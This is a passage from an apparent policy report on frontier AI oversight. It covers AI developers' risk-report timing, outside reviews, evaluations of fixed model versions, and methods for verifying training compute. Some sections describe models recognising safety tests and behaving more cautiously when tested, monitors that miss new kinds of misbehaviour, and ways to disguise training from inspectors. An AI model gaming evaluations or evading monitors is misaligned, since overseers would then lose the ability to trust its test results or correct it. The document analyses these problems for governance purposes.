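The coverage date adds to the delay. Suppose Anthropic publishes Risk Reports six months apart, each with a coverage date 30 days before publication, and releases a modest update the day after a coverage date. Anthropic would not have to include the update in a Risk Report until almost seven months after its release. The update's system card would be public in the meantime, but a system card does not have to assess the company's safeguards as a whole.

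Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August used the full allowance, with a coverage date of 15 July and publication on 14 August. It therefore did not have to cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the coverage date. It did include an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model, though weaker in some areas. Outsiders could not easily check whether the difference was slight. The fourfold rule at least used a number, although Anthropic measured it itself and called the method an open research question.

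The same report also shows what a regularly scheduled review can reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. As a result, it revised its earlier view of chemical and biological risk. A trigger based only on new capabilities could have missed the gap, because the fault was in the safeguards.

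It is also hard to know how long any such assessment remains reliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes another approach, in which Anthropic claimed that its conclusions also covered future models within a stated scope. Such an assessment expires when a model falls outside that scope, whatever the date, but someone has to notice when this happens.

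### Who checks the company's judgement

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They viewed it more favourably after studying the Risk Reports, which they valued for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed. They thought no other frontier company did this in a structured way. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

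The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. This partly answers the objection that the conditions were too narrow, though the trust has to know of a reason to request one.

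Anthropic has also invited reviews that the policy did not require. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and based its agreement on evidence that emerged only after the model's release. Anthropic's conclusion may have been right, but the company had not adequately supported it when it made its decision.

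In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's section on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

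The timetable matters more when risk is judged low because models are not yet capable enough, since every substantial update weakens that conclusion. An assessment that rested on strong safeguards would last longer. The review came 97 days after the coverage date, which is more than half of the longest interval between reports. At the faster rate of progress in the example above, effective compute would have tripled in that time.

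The October review was also relatively light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. It does not appear to have published a reply.

METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had seen much of the same evidence, so their disagreement suggests that a trigger based on a company's own determination can fail to go off even when the company acts in good faith.

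Readers cannot settle the question for themselves. METR discloses in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic replied that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to weigh it.

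Giving evaluators more continuous access could reduce the reliance on dates. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they could help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. These evaluators could examine a large update before Anthropic had decided whether it was significant. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. An embedded evaluator who found a dangerous change between reports could warn Anthropic but could not make it stop training.

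## What a test of one model version shows about the next

All of these schedules depend on snapshot evaluations, which are safety tests of one fixed version of a model. The results are a good guide only if people use the same weights that were tested and those weights stay the same until the next test. Developers sometimes train a model further between the test and the release. They also update products after launch without changing the product's name. A system that learns from its users could drift away from the tested version without a new release, though frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale.

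### Training after the test

Outside evaluators need time before a launch, so they often test an unfinished model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, two weeks before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges that both differed slightly from the version it released, and SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released version.

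Developers do the same in their own tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), all the hacking results come from near-final versions. OpenAI justifies this by saying that it added no training designed to improve hacking skills before the launch. This justification is reasonable but incomplete, because training for one purpose can improve other abilities. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites evidence that including computer code in pre-training data improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language.

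Sometimes a developer has a good reason to test a version other than the one it releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two products that share the same weights, describes how experts tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons. They generally used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version. A summary earlier in the document suggests that every test used the final version, so readers have to check which version produced each result.

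### Different versions under one name

Products also change after launch, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card warns that older models' scores may no longer match the published ones. OpenAI gave the same warning with GPT-5, and when it released GPT-5.6 it explained that it was "continually iterating" on its models.

The warning gives no measure of how much the models change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the PDF edition of the August document, has a table showing the share of responses that stayed within OpenAI's safety rules. It covers three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model, and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that replaced it.

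| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The May update cut the unsafe share in the sexual-content test from 16.4% to 1.1%. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the unsafe share fell to 3.3% in June and then tripled to 9.9% with the August model. OpenAI found that the August model did significantly worse, in the statistical sense, on gore, sexual content and the simulated self-harm conversations. Someone relying on the launch results would soon have overestimated the unsafe share, and the June results would have led them to underestimate it for August.

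These rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the product's filters. In live experiments, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It was still investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results.

A name and a date may not be enough to identify a model. From August, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, used the July version. The August version gave safe responses to 95.4% of the most dangerous biology requests, compared with 94.3% for the July version. The difference may be due to chance, because OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent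 testers could not readily tell whether the full model or a less capable one was answering under the name Claude Fable 5.

Changes to a test can also look like changes to a model. OpenAI reported a pass rate for GPT-5.3 Codex of 80% on a set of simulated network attacks in April and 76.9% in August. The rate fell only because the August set left out two scenarios that the model had passed.

### When a system learns from its users

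An essay from an Oxford research group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), sets out the problem of learning during use. Developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Freezing the weights is what keeps the evaluation valid. The essay imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that instead updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, its original test results could become unreliable in several ways:

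- CodeBot learns about hacking from security researchers with legitimate questions, so it becomes more capable than the tests showed.
- Users often object to refusals for good reasons. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot gradually refuses less.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the style of a safety test and behaves more cautiously when it sees one.

New learning can overwrite a model's safety training even without an attacker, because the weights that make the model refuse harmful requests also store its other abilities. Constant retesting might not solve this problem, because the model could learn from the tests.

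CodeBot is a thought experiment and the essay contains no measurements, but parts of it have real counterparts. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can change a model's behaviour in a way the developer did not want. Models' awareness of tests is already growing across ordinary releases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex expressed at least moderate awareness of being tested in 11.7% of samples, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also reports a significant increase for Claude Sonnet 5, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If newer models behave better partly because they recognise tests, a comparison with an older model will exaggerate the improvement.

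Cursor's is the commercial system closest to CodeBot, but each of its update cycles ends in a new fixed version. A snapshot evaluation of its Composer model therefore remains valid, but only for the few hours until the next version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest if it drifts further. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep its safety behaviour in a part of the network that does not change. They could also identify the internal features that produce refusals and check that these are still there after every batch of updates. This check could catch damage before it affects behaviour, but current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model. The Initiative acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

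### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues define learning during use more broadly, to include learning within one conversation, storing notes for later conversations, and changing the model's weights. The first two are already common, so a product's behaviour can change after testing even if its weights do not. Their definition excludes ordinary new releases because the developer makes those changes deliberately.

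They describe a system's answer as a random draw from

p(· | z, x)

where x is the user's request and z is the system's internal state, including the conversation so far, any stored notes and the weights. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same request always has the same range of likely answers. In a learning system, z depends on everything the system has experienced. Two copies of one product can therefore start out identical and end up behaving differently.

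Ideally, an evaluator would test each copy after every change. The paper calls this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. It proposes testing many copies in a simulated environment before release. Each copy would go through a long series of interactions, which evaluators could script, generate with simulated users or let the system choose. The evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to run their usual safety tests.

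The results would show which kinds of experience lead to unsafe behaviour, and how often. The developer could also use them to train a monitor to predict how a copy's behaviour will change, given its current state and expected inputs. After release, the monitor could warn the developer in time to intervene.

Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built this system, and their paper reports no experiments. The closest evidence they cite is Bigelow and colleagues' study of learning within a conversation, which used a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated.

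They also identify two reasons why the approach might fail. One is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially:

δ(t) = δ_0 × e^(λt)

Here δ_0 is the initial difference between two copies, δ(t) is the difference after t interactions, and λ is the growth rate. If differences doubled every 100 interactions, measuring the initial state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 330 interactions. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every simulated copy could settle into a safe pattern even though a rare series of inputs would lead to a dangerous one. One dangerous result would therefore prove that the danger exists, but it can't be ruled out by any number of safe results.

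Whether real systems behave this way is unknown. The paper recommends testing existing products to find out and designing future ones to be more predictable, for example by limiting how much they can learn before a review. Such limits would make a product less adaptable, so a company has a reason not to adopt them voluntarily.

### How large a safety margin must be

A developer that can't run a full evaluation on every version can require one well before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The margin has to be larger than the greatest gain the model could make before the next test:

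D − R > G + E

D is the score at which the model would be dangerous, R is the score that triggers a full review, G is the largest gain expected before the next test is complete, and E allows for measurement error. G must be larger than the average gain, because about half of all updates might exceed the average. Anthropic's early sixfold buffer in effective compute was based on the same reasoning.

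Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how large the margin might have to be. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts and GPT-5.5 solved 90.5%, a gain of 19 points in one release. If the dangerous level were 95% and a score of 80% triggered a full review, a model at 79% would not need one, but an equal gain would take its successor to 98%. The review would have to start below 76% to prevent this. Also allowing for the institute's margin of error for GPT-5.4, which was about 20 points, would lower the trigger to about 56%, a level GPT-5.4 had already passed.

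Gains can also come without further training. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation for each answer. On OpenAI's biochemistry test, it scored 39.3%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5 and 31.0% for GPT-5.4. The extra computation raised the score by 7 percentage points, about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

Past updates also do not reliably show how large the next gain could be. On 6 August, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below its Critical level for hacking. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had recognised the danger and tightened its safeguards before the release, but a margin based on small updates to GPT-5.6 would probably have been too narrow.

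Wide margins mean applying precautions to models that may not need them. Anthropic chose a wider margin for the filters that block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests.

### Checks between full evaluations

Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every update. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, had the new model write its own version of the last response, and used software to look for violations. It estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might break the harassment policy. The method uses realistic requests, but users may ask a new model for different things, and OpenAI warns that the estimates can be significantly biased.

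Rare failures are harder to measure. In a similar test on coding work inside OpenAI, both models showed serious misbehaviour in about 0.01% of cases. OpenAI used roughly 54,000 tasks in a later test of GPT-6 Astra. If an update doubled the failure rate, a test of that size on each version would find, on average, about five failures in the old version and eleven in the new one. Chance could easily produce that difference even if the rate had not changed.

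Forecasts from earlier versions can help a developer decide when to run a more expensive test. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend. Trends can mislead, though, when the training method or the underlying model changes. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on the gore test rose by an average of 11 points per update. At that rate, the next model would have scored about 94%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

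Monitoring can reveal problems that no test anticipated, but usually only after the model has started to misbehave. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves software tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A monitor can become outdated along with the tests, because developers usually calibrate it on the version they evaluated before release.

OpenAI examined a related weakness in the monitor it used with GPT-5.5. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and engineers removed its description of one type of misbehaviour at a time to see whether it would detect new types. It still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many new problems. OpenAI was developing further checks to flag unusual lower-rated cases for them.

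### Whether small releases make review easier

Frequent small releases give evaluators less to compare each time. If a safety score falls after three weeks of training, the developer has only three weeks of changes to investigate and can restore the previous version in the meantime. Outside reviewers can also save time by focusing on what changed. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* does this because system cards have become so frequent.

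The disadvantage is that no single release may seem different enough to justify a full review. OpenAI did not test the August version of GPT-5.6 for the ability to improve AI systems, because it performed much like the July version on other tests. Anthropic may omit its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier. Each decision saves effort on a test that would probably have found nothing, but many such decisions in a row could leave a large total change unexamined.

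OpenAI decided in advance that a 30-point increase on its biochemistry test from one model to the next would call for further investigation. Two successive gains of 25 points would raise the score from 31% to 81% without triggering an investigation.

Safety can also decline in steps too small to detect. On a test of extremist requests that combine text and images, GPT-5.3 Instant gave unsafe responses 1.1% of the time, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did so 5.0% of the time. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant, but did not report whether the larger difference from GPT-5.3 Instant was significant. Comparing each new version with the same older one would make such a decline easier to notice.

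Comparisons also carry forward any mistake in the original assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate of that risk from very low to low, partly because of recent incidents during hacking tests. This revised the assessment that Opus 5's release had relied on, though the model itself had not changed. A developer can find such errors only if it sometimes assesses a model from scratch, even when the latest update is small.

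## What outsiders can verify about training

Every compute threshold now in force depends on figures that developers report themselves. An inspector who doubts those figures has to check both whether the declared training compute is correct and whether the company did any large training it did not declare. Evidence on one question may not help with the other, since a company could report one model's compute accurately while training a second in secret.

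### Checking a declared amount

The easiest check is to compare estimates of training compute. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act already lets the regulator ask for the inputs to both standard methods, one based on the model's design and one on hardware records. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as a sign of non-compliance.

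A small gap between two estimates of training compute is weak evidence of misreporting, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For example, two methods could honestly give 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so comparing the estimates would not catch a company that understated its training tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion.

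Cloud companies can supply evidence that the developer does not control. They already record how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute, since the same chips may also have run experiments or served users. The method does not work for a company that owns its data centres, and works poorly for one that divides its work among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or from developers willing to request the records.

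A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so a high score from a model with low declared compute would look suspicious. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers report as well below the threshold. But training methods improve too quickly for the estimate to be precise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A new model that matches a year-old model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore have needed anywhere from 1.7 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

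### Looking for undeclared training

Undeclared training could take place in a known data centre, alongside other work, or in a hidden one. To detect it in known data centres, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must. To find hidden ones, regulators could keep a register of large clusters, built from public announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' records of large sales. Satellite images and energy data could reveal sites that nobody had reported.

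Larger data centres are harder to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a site that intelligence services might not find could pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within a year.

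Whistleblowers can help with both questions. Staff know things that technical records may not show, such as whether a restart was a recovery from a failure or the start of a new stage. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call such programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They warn, however, that the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

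### Shavit's scheme for proving what a chip did

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a much more ambitious check. As Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes it, the system would work as follows:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that in practice only those exact weights could produce.
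3. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript: the settings, the training data in order, and saved checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and collect the hashes. The developer must match each hash to a transcript.
5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors load a few of the saved checkpoints, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint, and see whether they get nearly the same weights.
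6. If the transcript holds up, the inspectors use it to calculate the training compute and check any other rule, such as a ban on certain data.

The developer reveals its data and weights only inside the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, because a large run uses many chips at once. If the inspection period is as long as the run, the number of chips to sample is

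s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × v)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the company's chips that the run must have used, and v is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot. Shavit assumes H100 chips at full speed, one snapshot every ten days on average, and a 90% chance of detection. A 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 3,860 chips. If the company owns 100,000, inspectors must sample about 62 a month. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the number rises to roughly 1,100. Fleet growth therefore makes a run of fixed size harder to find, although a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same fleet would take only about 110 samples a month.

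The stated chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, and a run that ends just above the limit leaves little time to take a snapshot that does. Inspectors can compensate by checking for runs above half the limit, so that the stated chance applies to runs that reach the full limit.

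### Whether the scheme can follow a lineage

Shavit's scheme does not require a training run to have a planned end. Snapshots of the model are taken at random times, and inspectors can check how much compute had been used to train it by each one.

The start of a run matters much more. Shavit would require every run to begin from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one finished. Under this rule, Moonshot could not have declared the second stage behind Kimi K2.5 as a separate run, because it began from the K2 base model. It would have had to present both stages as one history going back to K2's seed, so their compute would automatically be added together. Two models that branch from the same base would share the first part of their transcripts, which inspectors would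 need to verify only once. Shavit doesn't discuss either case, but the rule seems to accommodate both.

Other common practices fit less well:

- When a developer merges several models, it calculates the new weights with a formula, so there is no stretch of training to repeat. The transcript would need a different kind of entry.
- Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. To trace that model back to a seed, it would need Moonshot's transcript, including the training data.
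- Models trained before the system began would have no transcripts at all.

To stop developers from inventing a training transcript afterwards, Shavit suggests that they commit to their settings and data before training by having the chip log a hash of them. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces much of its training data during training, so developers cannot commit to that data in advance. Shavit left this problem unsolved, and reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training.

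Developers would also have to store a lot of data. A fragment of weights does not reveal the size of the run it came from, so they would have to keep transcripts for small experiments as well as large runs, and each checkpoint can take up terabytes. The biggest gap is in step 5, because researchers have found ways to fool the earlier verification methods that Shavit builds on, and nobody has yet published a replacement that is both efficient and provably secure.

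### Which methods exist

An April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The most relevant ones are below.

| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | Do not cover companies' own data centres |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Usable now to find large sites | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
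| Physical inspection | Usable now | Slow, and not continuous |
| Customer identity checks | Near term | Customers can use several providers |
| Chip ownership register | Near term | Needs reliable chip identification |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Up to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
| Proof of training, as in Shavit's scheme | Needs research | No secure and efficient protocol |
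| Approval codes from several governments before a run can start | Speculative | No prototype |

"Usable now" means that a working system or prototype exists, though regulators may not be using it for this purpose. Today's methods are mostly good at finding large clusters and recording how much customers use them, while methods for proving what a particular computation was are still under development.

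Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, confirm compliance alone: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance soon. Until researchers make substantial progress, companies or states could probably get around the three technical layers.

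### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can also check a company's whole fleet of chips instead of a single training run. In one version, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, the company declares everything its chips did. Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on trusted hardware, then check whether the declared jobs add up to the total activity measured by sensors. Any activity that the declared jobs don't account for needs an explanation.

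Counting a fleet's total chip-hours avoids most of the difficulties with defining a run. A stage that starts from old weights, a branch that the company later abandons and an experiment all use chip-hours, and the inspector doesn't have to decide which run they belong to. If the fleet grows during training, the total grows with it. But the total doesn't show how much compute went into any one model, so a rule that sets a threshold per model would still need transcripts or similar records.

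The accounts would have to be very accurate. One million H100s working at 40% of peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If inspectors could not account for 5% of that, the missing 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a run above the American state thresholds. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.7% of the total.

Uncertainty about utilisation makes verification harder. If a declared job ran at 30% of peak speed but could have run at 45%, the company could have finished it in two-thirds of the time and used the remaining time for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

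### Telling training from serving users

Companies use a large part of their fleets to answer users' requests, so the accounts also depend on distinguishing that work from training. Software can already do this fairly well when operators cooperate. The April survey cited a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against operators trying to disguise their work.

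*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights. Some ways of disguising the workload lowered accuracy, but a second test for weight updates recovered most of the loss.

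Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had proposed this kind of check, reasoning that most inference runs on a few popular models whose patterns inspectors could record. In Kimpson's test, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

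The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. At the same rate, separate monitors on a million chips would raise more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could investigate fewer false alarms by responding only when the monitors on many connected chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

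The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training, and nothing would reveal the mistake. Frequent model releases might make such errors more likely. An update that changes only the weights probably leaves the pattern much the same, but a new architecture would need a new recording.

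### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning includes some of the same work as serving users, because the model has to write many answers before the developer can update the weights. In a simple version, each token needs ten operations per parameter, and only two of them are for writing, but writing uses less of the chips' capacity. If writing runs at 10% of peak speed and the other steps run at 40%, writing takes half of the chip time.

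Developers can generate the answers used in training on separate chips, which may never update any weights. Gargiulo found that the weight update was the easiest sign of training to recognise, and Kimpson's monitor flags only work that looks different from permitted work, so both methods would probably classify those chips' work as ordinary inference. Each chip is in fact doing inference, but the classification would be misleading for the fleet as a whole because the answers are used to train a model.

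To resolve this, an inspector would have to find out where the text goes. Devices that intercept data between chips might show answers flowing to a training cluster instead of to users, or new weights coming back after each update. This evidence could still be ambiguous for a company such as Cursor, which trains on its users' reactions and releases new weights every few hours. The same answer serves a customer and later trains the model, so it doesn't fit exactly into any accounting category. More generally, according to the April survey, the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

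### How proposed international limits define training

Proposals for international limits need stronger verification than domestic laws do, because rival states will not accept each other's word. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement led by the United States and China. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The draft sets three levels:

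| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |

Post-training here means any run after a model's pre-training, and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The second stage of Kimi K2.5's training would therefore probably count as post-training, and its compute was 29 times the limit. DeepSeek's extension of V3 in August 2025 was much smaller, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would still have been illegal.

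The broad definition leaves little doubt about whether an activity is training, but it does not specify when two stages count as one run. The bans apply to each run, while the commentary describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. If each round of post-training counts as a separate run, a developer could do several that together exceed 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could still refuse any round above 10^22 FLOP.

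Approval works best for training that the developer has fully planned. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP begins, the developer must hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The agreement's technical body can approve small changes in advance and later ask for checkpoints or order a pause. As in Shavit's scheme, reinforcement learning fits this process poorly, because much of its data does not exist when the developer asks for permission.

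Besides defining training runs, the draft would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips, because training normally needs much more of it than inference does. This safeguard is weaker against training methods that need only infrequent communication between chips, and chips that only write answers for reinforcement learning might not need much bandwidth either. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which could shut down permitted services that inspectors could not distinguish from training.

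*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines limits on runs with controls on hardware. It discusses thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, and proposes chips that stop working when they reach a set number of operations. It acknowledges that some of these mechanisms, especially those that modify hardware, are not ready. Counting every operation on a chip would not require identifying where a run began, but the count would also include the work of serving users.

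Barnett, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on the draft agreement and asks what could make such limits unenforceable. Untracked chips, better distributed training and more efficient algorithms are among the dangers, because they could let developers train dangerous models below any practical threshold. The plan permits inference on existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous and cannot do much to help create models that are. If that assumption were wrong, governments would also have to monitor inference on far smaller clusters, since a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

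The assumption already looked less secure by November 2026, when METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a model can do AI research, an inspector who established that a cluster was only running inference would still not know whether the cluster was helping to build the next model.

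## Proposals to regulate companies, capacity or time periods instead of runs

A regulator that can't tell where a training run begins can still look at the company doing the training, the chips it uses, how much computing it does in a year or what its models can do. The regulator could also keep a compute threshold for each model but raise it as the largest known model grows.

| Basis of the rule | What the regulator measures | When duties begin | As capacity grows | If training never stops |
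|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yearly spending on AI development | When past or planned spending passes a limit | Spending rises with it | No effect |
| Fleet | Combined speed of the chips a company can use | When it gains access to enough chips | Each new building counts as it opens | No effect |
| Rolling total | FLOP performed in the past 12 months | When the total passes a limit | The total rises faster | Old work drops out after a year |
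| Capability | Test results | When a test finds a dangerous ability | No effect | Someone must keep testing |
| Moving threshold | A model's compute relative to the largest known model's | When a model comes close enough to the largest | The threshold rises as the largest runs grow | Someone must still count each model's compute |

### Regulating the developer as a whole

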